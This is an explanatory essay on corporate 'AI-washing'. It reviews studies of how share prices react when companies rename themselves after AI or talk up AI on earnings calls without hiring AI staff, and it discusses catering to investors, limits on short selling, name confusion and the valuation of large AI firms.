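None of the four former crypto miners that Reuters lists as having moved into AI computing has "AI" in its name. Applied Blockchain became Applied Digital in early 2023, dropping "Blockchain" without adding "AI". The list is a journalist's selection of notable companies and leaves out miners that tried the same move and failed. Still, it fits the view that a company with signed contracts needs the label less, because investors can already see what it does from its customers and revenue.

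### From "AI" to "superintelligence"

Small companies have also begun to use the word "superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. DarkHorse Technologies, a Nasdaq company that has installed bitcoin-mining machines at three sites, is planning "superintelligence factories", according to IT Business Net's *DarkHorse Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). The factories would focus on inference, which means running trained AI models. The company has contracts for about 100 megawatts of power, half of it in operation and half for a site still under development.

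DarkHorse uses the word for a planned product but not in its name. None of Lamont's 11 published examples uses it either, while seven of their new names contain "AI". One company's press release doesn't establish a trend, but adding the word to a business plan is easier than changing a company's name, so a new fashion could well appear in announcements first.

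## Do investors reward companies for talking about AI they do not have?

Investors seem to reward AI talk slightly at first. Among American companies outside the technology industry, heavy AI talk on an earnings call was associated with a share-price gain of about 0.25% over three days. Companies that talked about AI but had no employees working on it appear to have lost that gain within about six months, although the evidence for this is weaker.

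These effects are far smaller than the 74% average gain for companies that took dot-com names, but many more companies talk about AI than rename themselves after it. Li found that the share of US listed companies mentioning AI rose from almost none in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024 on earnings calls, where managers present quarterly results to investors and analysts. Much of the growth followed the release of ChatGPT, after which the number of sentences mentioning AI on calls rose more than fivefold, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?*. Jia and three co-authors found that the share of calls discussing generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon afterwards, according to *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, a summary of their work by the asset manager Mirova.

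### Measuring talk and walk

Li's study compares what managers said about AI with the people their companies employed. The July 2025 version covers calls from the start of 2016 to mid-2024. Li excluded technology companies because they sell AI. Li also excluded companies with fewer than 100 employees in the data and companies that never discussed AI on a call, leaving 721 companies and 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter).

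To measure AI talk, Li used only the managers' prepared remarks and ignored the question-and-answer session. Software that learns which words people use in similar contexts picked out the 100 terms closest to "AI" in each year's transcripts and gave each a similarity score. ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage that contained such terms. Li kept a passage only if the answers indicated that the company was currently investing in AI, was not outsourcing the work and needed employees with AI skills. The score is

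AI talk = 100 × sum over terms (similarity to "AI" × number of uses) / total words

AI walk comes from résumé data supplied by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. A job counts as AI-related if its description contains at least one term from that year's list:

AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs this quarter / all jobs with descriptions last quarter

If a manager uses three AI terms in a 4,000-word presentation, each with a similarity of 0.7, the talk score is 100 × 2.1 / 4,000, or about 0.053. This is slightly more than one standard deviation (0.051), the unit in which Li reports results. It would also put the call in the top 5% of a sample in which more than three-quarters of firm-quarters scored zero. An increase of one standard deviation is therefore roughly the difference between never mentioning in-house AI and mentioning it three times.

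The walk scores are low too, averaging 0.39, or about one AI job in 250. The median is 0.04, or one in 2,400, so a few heavy employers of AI staff pull up the average.

### Did hiring follow the talk?

Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff, but a company that starts talking more does not then hire more. The first finding reflects differences between companies. A large insurer may discuss AI on every call and employ many data scientists, while a small furniture chain does neither. But if the insurer talks about AI more than usual, investors cannot infer that its AI staff will grow.

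Li tested the link between AI talk and AI walk with firm fixed effects, which subtract each company's own average so that only its changes over time remain. When Li compared different companies, talk one standard deviation higher in each of the previous eight quarters went with 0.67 standard deviations more AI walk, but the figure fell to 0.002 when Li compared each company with itself. Larger and better-funded companies both talk and hire more, which explains nearly all of the link.

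Talk predicted hiring better in earlier years. Before 2019, the same eight-quarter total within a company was 0.33, and six of the eight estimates were statistically significant at the 10% level or better. After 2019, the total was 0.05, and none of the estimates was significant. The size of the change is uncertain because the earlier period can contain only about a year of hiring. Each estimate needs eight earlier quarters of talk, and the transcripts begin in 2016.

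In a later conference poster, Li counted 246 individual AI-washing incidents between the start of 2016 and mid-2022, defining an incident as AI talk followed by two years without any AI hiring. Most of the companies were manufacturers, and smaller companies and those with less capital equipment were more likely to do it. Because the data end in mid-2024 and each incident requires two years of follow-up, the count includes none from after ChatGPT's release.

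To check that AI walk measures something real, Li tested whether it predicted AI patents. A company whose walk was one standard deviation higher filed about a quarter more AI patents in the next quarter, and its patents were worth more and received more citations. Higher talk was associated with about 3% fewer patents. This is good evidence that walk measures the ability to invent AI, but weaker evidence that it measures the ability to use AI, because a retailer that uses a forecasting system it bought has no reason to patent anything.

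### Who talked more after ChatGPT

Chief executives who own a lot of their company's shares gain most when the price rises. Li measured this with delta, the dollar change in a chief executive's wealth when the share price moves 1%. After ChatGPT's release, companies in the top fifth for delta increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies in the bottom fifth, or two or three extra mentions in a 4,000-word presentation. Their AI walk rose by at most 0.07 standard deviations more. The gap between talk and walk did not differ significantly between the two groups in the year before the release, but a clear difference appeared two quarters after it.

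The result fits the idea that chief executives talk up AI for personal gain. But delta is measured in dollars, so the top fifth probably consists mostly of large companies and companies run by their founders. Analysts may have pressed large companies harder about AI, or founders may have been more excited by it. Li controlled for company size, but not for the possibility that size began to matter more once ChatGPT appeared.

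Li also found that managers talk more about AI just before their companies sell new shares. A financial motive explains this timing better than enthusiasm does.

### What the talk was worth

The table shows Li's estimates of how much one standard deviation more talk or walk added to a company's abnormal return, controlling for company characteristics. The three-day figures are cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) and the others are buy-and-hold abnormal returns (BHARs). The second row is the sum of two of Li's estimates.

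| One standard deviation more of | 3 days | 180 days | 270 days | 360 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talk, with some AI staff in the next year | +0.25 | +0.87 | +1.47 | +1.39 |
| Talk, with no AI staff in the next year | +0.13 | −0.01 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Walk | −0.32 | +5.4 | +24.2 | +25.2 |

Li's paper gives the three-day effect as 0.25 basis points, while the poster gives 0.2%. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two differ by a factor of nearly 100. The paper's tables show that the 0.25 must be in percentage points. In the same regression, an earnings surprise of typical size moved the price by about 1.0 in the same units. The standard error of 0.086, with 17,659 observations, also implies that three-day returns typically varied by roughly 11 units (0.086 × √17,659). Around earnings announcements, both numbers are plausible as percentages but far too small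 as basis points.

The three-day gain is therefore about 0.25%. That is $5 million for a company worth $2 billion, and $100,000 for a chief executive who holds $40 million of its shares. The gain is still far too small to notice on any one call.

The timing of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Li's text describes the gain as an immediate reaction to the talk, but the table labels the talk as coming from the quarter before each return. If that label is right, the gain came around the next earnings announcement, about three months after the managers spoke.

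The paper and the poster also differ on long-run returns. According to the paper's tables, AI talk was still associated with higher returns a year later at companies with AI staff, and the gain reversed only at companies without any. The poster reports that the gains from AI talk reversed overall, to −1.9% within a year. The tables support a reversal only at companies without AI staff, and even that is uncertain because they do not show whether the −1.16 in the second row differs reliably from zero.

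The two versions may disagree because the paper measured talk about current AI projects and the poster measured talk about future plans. The estimated one-year gain from a one-standard-deviation increase in AI walk also fell, from 25% in the paper to 9.3% in the poster. That drop makes the estimate a poor basis for a precise claim, but both versions found that AI staff were associated with higher returns and that empty talk was not.

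Even a real reversal need not mean that investors had been fooled. Li identified empty talk by looking at a company's staff over the four quarters after the call, which nobody could see on the day. A company that runs into trouble after an honest announcement will often freeze hiring, and its shares will fall, so it would look like a company that had exaggerated and been caught.

The gains to companies with real AI expertise may partly reflect the AI boom. Investors bid up these companies in 2023 and 2024, so those that already employed AI specialists would have benefited even if their AI projects had earned nothing yet. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies by AI talk on earnings calls and by AI effort, also found overvaluation in the first three quarters after AI-washing.

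### Were professional investors taken in?

Li used a language model to read fund prospectuses and identified 98 funds that invest in AI companies. Companies with one standard deviation more AI walk were held by about 0.28 more of these funds, a large difference given an average of 0.83. The same increase in talk went with 0.05 more funds, or 0.01 fewer at companies with no AI staff the next year. Li describes this last result as a penalty for empty talk, but it is so close to zero that the funds seem to have ignored such talk.

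Funds of all kinds showed a similar pattern. Walk was associated with about 12 more funds holding the shares and talk with 2.7 more, but talk was associated with only about 0.3 more when the company had no AI staff. If professional funds mostly ignored empty talk, other investors probably did more of the buying behind the three-day gain, although Li's data do not identify the buyers.

*Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether investors could profit from public information about AI use. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers worked with Larridin, which scores companies' AI adoption. They studied about 500 large American companies, leaving out five chip makers whose extreme results could have dominated the averages. They tested Larridin's scores, their own ratings of how annual reports described AI, and the share of job advertisements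 for people who build AI systems. None of these measures predicted returns over the four months from 20 January 2026 once they controlled for sector, size and earlier growth.

Companies whose annual reports gave the most concrete accounts of AI, with named systems in use and measured results, had revenue growth 8 percentage points higher than those with the vaguest accounts. Together with the finding on returns, this suggests that share prices already reflected what the public documents disclosed. But a single four-month window is a weak test, and Li's estimates for AI walk became large only after about nine months. Larridin also has a commercial interest in showing that AI adoption scores are informative, though not in the finding on returns.

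### Concrete plans and vague mentions before the boom

*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (Basnet, Elias and colleagues, 2025) covers annual reports filed from 2005 to 2018, before most investors paid attention to AI. The team searched the reports of 2,615 American companies for 18 terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Two members read each mention, and a third settled disagreements. They classed a mention as actionable if it came with a specific plan, speculative if the plan was vague, and irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's own business.

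Basnet and colleagues measured value with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. In the year after a company first mentioned AI with a specific plan, the ratio rose by 5.5% more than would otherwise be expected. After a first speculative mention, it rose by 2.1%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that investors could tell substance from hype.

The figures support that conclusion only weakly. The gap between 5.5% and 2.1% is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The estimate for irrelevant mentions was 4.7%, the same as for all actionable mentions combined, and it was not statistically significant largely because there were only 79 of them. An irrelevant mention should add no value, so a gain of that size suggests that something other than the AI plan raised the value of companies that began to mention AI.

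The companies' later behaviour is better evidence that the actionable mentions had substance. Research spending rose by 3.4% of total assets after an actionable mention, and patents increased too, while neither changed significantly after a speculative one. Li similarly found that AI talk predicted hiring before 2019. In those years investors had some reason to take AI talk seriously.

Basnet and colleagues found no abnormal return in the three days around the filing of the annual report. These reports often repeat what managers have already told investors, so any price reaction may have come earlier. The value gains were smaller in years with more Google searches for AI terms, which suggests that AI mentions became less informative as they became more fashionable.

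### More talk, but also more use

Companies have talked more about AI since 2022, but this does not show that they went from using AI to only talking about it. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 33,064 SEC filings by companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at any time from 2017 to 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as describing use only if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and stated that the technology was already in use.

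| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages describing use, per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing use | 25.8% | 13.5% |
| Share describing plans | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Share that was general or unclear | 66.4% | 80.6% |

Passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent and statements of AI use 3.3 times as frequent, so the share of those passages describing use fell by almost half. Karasan calls this dilution, as distinct from displacement, in which statements of use would become rarer as other AI talk replaced them. The share also fell in annual reports alone, and a shift towards different sectors or types of filing did not explain the fall.

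Dilution does not prove deception. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks, and warnings that rivals may use AI better or that AI may leak customer data count as passages that do not describe use. Suppose a bank mentions AI four times in its 2021 filings, once to describe a fraud-detection system. In 2024 it describes three systems in use and adds 20 warnings about regulation, security and competition. The share of passages describing use falls from 25% to 13%, even though the bank uses more AI and every sentence may be true.

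The share of passages about plans did not rise, though one might expect it to if companies had been promising AI they did not have. Karasan's measure cannot detect the simplest kind of AI-washing, in which a company falsely states that it uses AI. Such a claim would raise the share of passages describing use and make the filings look more substantial.

In 2023, passages about AI rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while statements that a company was using AI stayed at about nine. Those statements then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Filings alone cannot show whether companies talked about AI first and adopted it a year later, or learned to describe vague projects in more definite language.

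### Companies in China

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) applied Li's approach to about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial and information technology companies. Its talk score multiplies the frequency of AI terms in a company's reports by one plus an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. A model that reads images and text assigns the exaggeration score. A chart with real performance figures that match the text scores near 0, and a stock picture beside grand claims scores near 1.

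Their index of real investment combines the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its pay that goes to technical research staff. Much of this would count research of any kind, so a company with good chemists could appear to have invested in AI. As in Li's study, companies that talked more about AI also tended to invest more, but changes in a company's talk did not predict changes in its investment.

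Wen and Guo flagged a company as AI-washing when its talk about AI was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. The flag caught 12.4% of firm-quarters. That figure is weak evidence of how common AI-washing is, because 15% of firm-quarters (30% × 50%) would meet both conditions if talk and investment were unrelated.

The price pattern resembled the American one but was larger. One standard deviation more talk about AI was associated with a gain of about 1.2% over the seven days around an earnings announcement. Over 180 days, the same increase had no clear effect at most companies, but at flagged companies it was associated with a return about 7 percentage points lower. Long-term institutional investors reduced their holdings in flagged companies that talked a lot about AI, while short-term institutions bought more.

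Wen and Guo said they would measure returns around the date when the media or a regulator first identified a company as AI-washing, but their results use earnings announcements instead. This loss therefore does not show how prices react when somebody exposes a false claim. The flag also relies on investment during the following year, which overlaps with the 180 days. A company whose shares fell for some other reason might have cut its research budget because of the fall and been flagged as a result.

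Companies that Wen and Guo flagged for AI-washing had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021. This suggests a habit of catering to investors more than a one-off misjudgement about AI.

### Can software detect AI-washing?

Comparing a company's talk about AI with its hiring can raise suspicion, but it cannot identify which statements are untrue. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, a second study by the same two researchers (Wen and Guo, 2026), tries to do that. Their software extracts individual claims from a company's reports, searches its images and videos for evidence that supports or contradicts each one, and then checks the claims against patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

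In one example, a manufacturer wrote that AI inspected products on all 12 of its production lines with 99.7% accuracy. Its own video showed a person manually checking the parts the system had flagged. The company had filed no AI patents in two years and advertised no AI jobs.

Wen and Guo trained the software on disclosures from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on disclosures from 2024 and 2025, where it reached an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged companies that really were AI-washing) with recall (the share of AI-washing companies that the software flagged):

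F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.891 × 0.874 / (0.891 + 0.874) = 0.88

Software that used text alone scored 0.66. A version of Li's method scored 0.67, but it used patents and research spending instead of résumés, so the comparison was not a fair test of Li's own measure.

The high score partly reflects how the researchers labeled the cases. They flagged companies with a lot of AI disclosure and little AI investment as likely cases, and experts reviewed only a sample. The software then received data on patents, hiring and research spending, so it may have partly relearned the rule that produced the labels. It also caught 89% of the cases where China's securities regulator had found violations, which is more convincing.

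Among a sample of companies that the software wrongly flagged, 41% were young businesses with ambitious but sincere plans and no patents or staff to show yet. Among the cases it missed, 38% were companies that had made diagrams and videos to match their false claims. An investor reading a company's presentation would probably make the same mistakes. In a small trial, though, regulatory analysts who received the software's evidence reports detected more cases and finished 43% faster.

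### Bought AI and misread sentences

Résumés do not reveal AI that a company buys. A hospital group that licenses software to read scans may have the same staff list as before. Li tried to avoid this problem by discarding passages that mentioned outsourcing, but a manager who announces "our new AI assistant" may not name the supplier. Buying AI also became much easier during the period Li studied, especially once companies could pay for access to models such as ChatGPT. Some of the growing gap between talk and walk may therefore reflect a shift from building AI to buying it.

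Résumé data may also miss recent hires. Li notes that more jobs lack descriptions in later years. If people tend to fill in the description some time after starting a job, the data will undercount AI staff in the latest years. Some employees may also add "AI" to their own job descriptions for the same reason that managers add it to presentations, which would inflate the count.

The other weak point is the use of language models to sort the sentences. Li's paper reports no comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those of human readers. Karasan did make such a comparison, and found that a small language model missed 43% of the passages that described real use, while about one in five of the passages it labelled as use did not describe it. Correcting the errors with 1,000 passages that a person had checked raised the estimated share describing use from 11.6% to 16.5%. ChatGPT may be more accurate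 than the small model, but Li's task was also harder, because ChatGPT had to judge whether the work was in-house and whether it required AI skills.

Classification errors matter most for Li's finding that talk does not predict hiring. Random errors in a measure push its estimated effects towards zero, so even honest talk would seem to predict nothing if it were measured badly. The problem is worse when researchers look only at changes within each company, because the real changes are small and errors make up more of the measured variation. Using the same method, Li did find that talk predicted hiring before 2019, so the method can detect a link. For the later years, it is unclear how much of the missing link reflects exaggeration and how much reflects AI bought from other companies and misread sentences.

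Random errors are less of a problem for the estimated three-day price gain of 0.25%, because they would make the estimate too small. The true reward for AI talk could be somewhat larger.

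## Are these price jumps mispricing, and what do they say about large AI companies?

Some of these price jumps are mispricing. The clearest evidence comes from companies whose shares soared because their names happened to contain a fashionable word, although they had announced nothing. But this is weak evidence about whether Nvidia and the other large AI companies are mispriced, because they are profitable and their share prices depend on how long those profits keep growing.

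When a company does announce something, a jump in its price may have a sensible explanation.

### When a jump makes sense

Changing a company's name costs money and publicly commits its managers to a direction, so investors may reasonably treat it as news about strategy. If so, prices should rise most at the companies whose business is changing most. This explanation doesn't fit the dot-com companies well, because their shares jumped by similar amounts regardless of how involved they were with the internet.

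New financing can also justify a large gain, especially at a company about to close. Cash alone adds little for existing shareholders, because the lender receives a claim worth about as much as the money. Shareholders gain only if the company invests the money at a profit. Allbirds, for example, gained $126 million in market value on a plan backed by up to $50 million of notes. Leaving aside the value of survival, $50 million of GPUs would have had to be worth $176 million to the company to justify that gain, or $3.52 for each dollar spent. The only lease it had signed by the end of June will bring in about $1.32 over three years for each dollar it spent on the servers.

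A cheap share can also behave like an option, a bet with a limited loss and a large possible gain. Suppose a company owes $30 million and its assets will be worth either $20 million or $40 million, with equal chances. Shareholders will get nothing or $10 million, so the shares are worth $5 million. The managers then switch to a riskier business that will be worth either nothing or $60 million, again with equal chances. The average is still $30 million, but shareholders will now get nothing or $30 million, so the shares are worth $15 million.

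The share price has tripled without any improvement in the company's average prospects. The extra $10 million comes from the creditors, whose expected repayment falls from $25 million to $15 million after the switch. The argument therefore works for a company with heavy debts. At a company without debts, shareholders bear the whole loss if the new business fails, so more risk doesn't help them.

### How uncertainty can raise a price

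Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, have made an influential case that very high prices during a technology boom can be reasonable. Their argument starts from the Gordon growth model, which values a share whose dividend grows at a constant rate for ever:

price = dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors require. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) works through the formula for a share with a $1 dividend and a 10% discount rate.

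| Dividend growth | Average growth | Value of the share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for certain | 5% | $20.00 |
| 4% or 6%, equally likely | 5% | $20.83 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 5% | $55.56 |
| 1% (60% chance) or 9% (40% chance) | 4.2% | $46.67 |

Uncertainty raises the value because the good outcome adds far more than the bad one takes away. At 9% growth the share is worth $100, and at 1% it is still worth $11. In the last row, a small change in the odds cuts the value by 16%, which helps explain why such shares are volatile.

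Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, applied this reasoning to internet shares. Critics had argued that no company could grow fast enough to justify the prices. With a 20% discount rate, a share priced at 50 times its dividend needs growth of 18% a year if investors know the growth rate. If they think it could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average rate they expect needs to be only 13.06%.

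This example depends heavily on its most optimistic outcomes. Its numbers require a range of growth rates that reaches about 19.99%, where the formula gives a share value of more than 7,000 times the dividend. Growth rates in the top percentage point of the range have a 7% chance of occurring but account for about 62% of the share's value. If growth could not exceed 19%, the share would be worth about 26 times its dividend instead of 50. No company can grow at nearly 20% forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy.

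Pástor and Veronesi use the formula only as an illustration. Their full model compares a company's market value with its book value (the net assets in its accounts) and allows for competitors arriving at any time and wiping out its extra profits. They calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify the Nasdaq's prices on 10 March 2000, the day it peaked. They argue that this amount is high but plausible, because it would also produce share prices about as volatile as the real ones.

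The weak point is that Pástor and Veronesi inferred the uncertainty from the prices, so their method would have produced a high estimate of uncertainty even if enthusiasm had inflated the prices. The volatility check helps less than it seems to, because speculative trading also makes prices volatile. They do offer some evidence that doesn't come from share prices, such as a wider spread of profits among Nasdaq companies in those years. In a later exchange, *Uncertainty and Valuations* (2016), they rejected a test of their theory by two other economists, Cremers and Yan, but agreed that the profession needed to think harder about measurement.

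The theory is less useful for small companies that rename themselves. Uncertainty can explain why a risky company is worth a lot, but not why it is worth 74% more after adding ".com", unless the new name gives it a chance of some large success that it didn't have before. Pástor and Veronesi draw the same distinction, citing the dot-com renaming study as a good example of apparent irrationality while arguing that investors did not necessarily overvalue the Nasdaq as a whole.

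### Catering to a fashion

Behavioural economists start instead with managers who know that investors are overpaying for something and cater to that demand. Lamont quotes a 2013 survey by Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler, who call name changes some of the "simplest and most colorful examples" of catering. A company's name would be irrelevant in an efficient market, but if investors are overpaying for a category of shares, a company can associate itself with that category by changing its name, at a modest cost.

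Whether it does so depends on how much its managers care about today's share price. Suppose a new name will add $10 million to the company's market value for a year or two and cost $1 million that the company never recovers. A manager interested only in long-run value will refuse. A manager who gives today's price a weight of w, and long-run value a weight of 1 − w, will change the name if

w × 10 > (1 − w) × 1

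which is true whenever w is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A manager who plans to sell shares soon, on the company's behalf or personally, could easily care that much.

If companies choose names to cater to investors, they should adopt fashionable names and drop unfashionable ones, and they have done both. Rau and colleagues found that companies gained by dropping ".com" after the crash. Lamont reports that in March 2026, after months of headlines about Greenland, Klotho Neuroscience became Greenland Mines and Pelican Acquisition became Greenland Energy. Sincere changes of strategy would also follow fashion, since new opportunities attract attention. Catering is the better explanation when the new business is unrelated to what the company is good at.

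The theory also needs buyers who respond to categories. *Comovement* (Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler, 2002) describes investors who sort shares into groups and move money in and out of a whole group at once, which makes its members rise and fall together whether or not their profits do. Sorting saves effort. According to a 2025 study by Laarits and Wurgler, cited by Lamont in *A quantum of confusion*, the typical American individual investor spends about six minutes on research per trade, which is enough time to read a company's name and look at a chart but hardly enough to read its accounts.

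When investors' attention is limited, even old news can move a price. In 1998 the *New York Times* ran a Sunday article about a possible cancer treatment that EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, was developing. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on the Friday before. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52 that day, and were still closing above $30 three weeks later. The journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the same breakthrough more than five months earlier.

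Either EntreMed's $12 share price had been too low for five months or the later price was too high. It is hard to see how fame could quadruple the company's value over a weekend, though it may be worth something to a company looking for partners and money.

### Why short sellers often leave the price alone

If a share is plainly overpriced, traders should be able to profit by correcting the price. They usually do this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. Counterpoint Global's *Who Is On the Other Side?* (2026), a survey of market efficiency, lists the costs of closing gaps between price and value as one of the things that determine how efficient a market is. For a tiny company, those costs can be larger than the gap.

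Suppose a microcap announces an AI name and its shares rise from $2 to $10. To bet against them, a trader who thinks they are worth $3 must find a broker with shares to lend. There may be none, because large funds supply most of the shares that brokers lend and own few shares in companies this small. If the trader finds 1,000 shares, selling them raises $10,000, which the broker keeps as security along with a deposit of, say, $5,000 from the trader. The trader must still return 1,000 shares, whatever it costs to buy them back.

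Suppose the broker also requires the trader's own money in the account to stay at or above 30% of the current value of the borrowed shares.

| Share price | Cost of buying back 1,000 shares | Trader's money left | Minimum required | Extra cash needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $900 | – |
| $10 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | – |
| $12 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $3,600 | $600 |
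| $15 | $15,000 | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| $20 | $20,000 | −$5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |

If a trader shorts a stock at $10, the broker will ask for more cash once the price passes about $11.54, a rise of only 15%. A trader who cannot pay has to buy the shares back at a loss, which pushes the price up further. Allbirds shares fell back to their old price within five months, but they touched $24.31 on the first day, so a trader who had shorted them at $10 that morning could have been ruined before the price fell.

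Waiting is expensive too. If the lender charges 100% a year, a fairly common fee when few shares are available, and the price stays at $10, the fee uses up the trader's $7-a-share profit in about eight and a half months. The lender can also usually demand the shares back at any time.

The potential profit is also small. A billion-dollar fund that managed to sell short $300,000 of the shares at $10 and buy them back at $3 would earn $210,000, or about 0.02% of its assets. Few professionals would bother, so the people who wanted the shares set the price.

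The companies themselves are better placed to profit, because they can issue new shares without borrowing any. Greenland Technologies, the New Jersey machinery company that investors have confused with the territory, filed for a securities offering on 14 January 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Greenland Technologies Holding Corporation (GTEC)*. Its shares had just risen 31% in a week.

### Companies with a fashionable name by accident

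Rational explanations for the price jump after a renaming all depend on the company having announced something. Companies that already had the fashionable word in their names allow a cleaner test of mispricing. They announced nothing, so if those explanations were right, their share prices should not have moved.

In late 2024 Amazon and Google released news about quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines can. Small investors rushed to buy shares on the theme. Lamont checked daily lists of the 50 shares that Korean individual investors bought most and found seven American-listed companies with "quantum" or "quanta" in their names. Only three mentioned quantum computing in their latest annual reports. Among the other four, Quantum Corporation, a technology hardware company, rose 1,151% in November and December, and Quantum-SI,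 a life-sciences company, rose 285%.

Every company on the list with a market value under about $200 million at least tripled in value, whatever its business, while confused buying had no visible effect on the larger ones. The sample is only seven companies, and Lamont chose them from lists of shares that people were already buying, so it would miss a small company with "quantum" in its name that nobody noticed. Still, the pattern is very hard to explain by profits.

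As with promoted shares, some buyers may have known the shares were overpriced and hoped to sell them to people who did not. Lamont describes a Korean company that publicly denied any connection with a politician, and small investors ignored the denial. In the quantum case, Lamont thinks ignorance is the better explanation, but prices alone can't show which explanation is right, and the price is wrong either way.

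The managers' behaviour fits catering to investors. None of Quantum Corporation's 206 press releases from 2019 to 2024 contained the phrase "quantum computing", but one in January 2025 mentioned "quantum computing-inspired algorithms". Lamont knew of no "quantum" company that had told investors they were making a mistake. By contrast, when First Republic Bank was failing in March 2023, the unrelated Republic First Bancorp quickly issued a clarification because the confusion threatened to lower its share price.

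That same January, Quantum Corporation announced plans to sell up to $200 million of new shares, although its market value had been $21 million in October. Selling overpriced shares can partly justify their price, because the cash raised makes the company more valuable. At its share price at the end of December, Quantum would have been worth about $263 million. If it had sold $200 million of shares at that price, and the existing business was really worth only $21 million, the company would have been worth $221 million after the sale. The old shareholders would have owned 57% of that, or about $125 million, six times what they started with. The new buyers would have paid $200 million for a stake worth about $95 million.

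Greenland Technologies is a similar case on a smaller scale. The company was worth only $17.9 million after its 31% gain in January 2026, as Root reported in *Greenland Technologies Stock Soars*. But a 65% jump in 2025 came as the company reported a $15.1 million profit after a loss the year before, according to Dunne's *Electric machinery maker Greenland sees 65% spike from financial turnaround*. That was real news, so not every jump in the company's shares is evidence of confusion.

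Older cases involve ticker symbols, the short codes used to place orders. MCI Communications traded as MCIC, while MCI was the ticker of a fund, MassMutual Corporate Investors, according to a customer note from the bank F&M Trust. *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices (MCI–MCIC)* (Rashes, 2001) found that the returns and trading volumes of a pair of companies with similar tickers moved together over short periods. The gaps between price and estimated value mostly closed within several days, although some of the joint movement may have lasted longer. Professional traders seemed to have only a limited ability to close these gaps.

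Confusion over names or tickers usually distorts prices much less than it did for the "quantum" shares. *How Much Do Investors Trade Because of Name/Ticker Confusion?* (Balashov and Nikiforov, 2019) found that trading moved together in 12% to 25% of pairs of companies with similar names or tickers. It attributes about 5% of trading turnover to mistakes. When one company's price moved sharply, the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of the company bought by mistake was only 0.5% over three hours. The joint trading stopped when the cause of the confusion disappeared, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

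A word can therefore move a share price a great deal, but only when the company is small and the market is in a frenzy. Both are often true when a company renames itself after AI. These renamings also come with some news, however thin, so the evidence on investor confusion can't show how much of any one jump was a response to the word.

### From microcaps to Nvidia

After Allbirds's jump, the analyst Ed Elson argued that expectations for AI had become "untethered from reality", as South reports in *A Shoe Company Rebranded as an AI Firm*. But he also distinguished empty pivots from companies that were building AI businesses. Lamont illustrated the gap by comparing Nvidia's annual revenue of $216 billion with the $550 earned by Myseum, the other company whose AI name made headlines that month.

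The quantum episode suggests why small companies are poor guides to large ones. If confused investors bought $100 million of shares, that would be almost five times what Quantum Corporation was worth before the frenzy, but about 0.002% of Nvidia's $4.8 trillion value when Lamont wrote. Large companies also have more professional shareholders, and the American investment funds in Li's study of earnings calls seem to have ignored AI talk by companies with no AI staff.

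But a boom that affects every kind of investor can also move the share prices of large companies. Lamont's example is the networking equipment maker Cisco, which was overpriced in 1999 because investors were overvaluing everything related to the internet. The odd behaviour of tiny internet companies on the pink sheets was a clue to what investors liked. Lamont therefore gives microcap renamings a little weight as evidence about Nvidia. In April 2026 he doubted that the market as a whole was in a bubble, because more important indicators, such as the volume of new shares companies were selling, had not changed.

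That seems about right, though the evidence is weaker than in 1999, because few AI name changes seem to have raised share prices the way dot-com name changes did.

Short sellers can borrow Nvidia shares far more easily than those of a microcap, which removes several of the obstacles, but they still risk being early. The Nasdaq index stood at 1,114 in both August 1996 and October 2002, according to Pástor and Veronesi. In between it reached 5,048.62. An investor who bet against it in August 1996 would have faced a loss of 353% of the original stake by March 2000, and would have had to wait another two and a half years to break even, before any fees. So the absence of successful bets against large AI companies isn't good evidence that their prices are right.

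### Are the large AI companies overvalued?

An investor could accept everything above about labels and still think the AI sector is fairly priced. Judging the sector's price requires forecasting its profits and choosing a fair return for its risk, which is the joint-hypothesis problem on a much larger scale.

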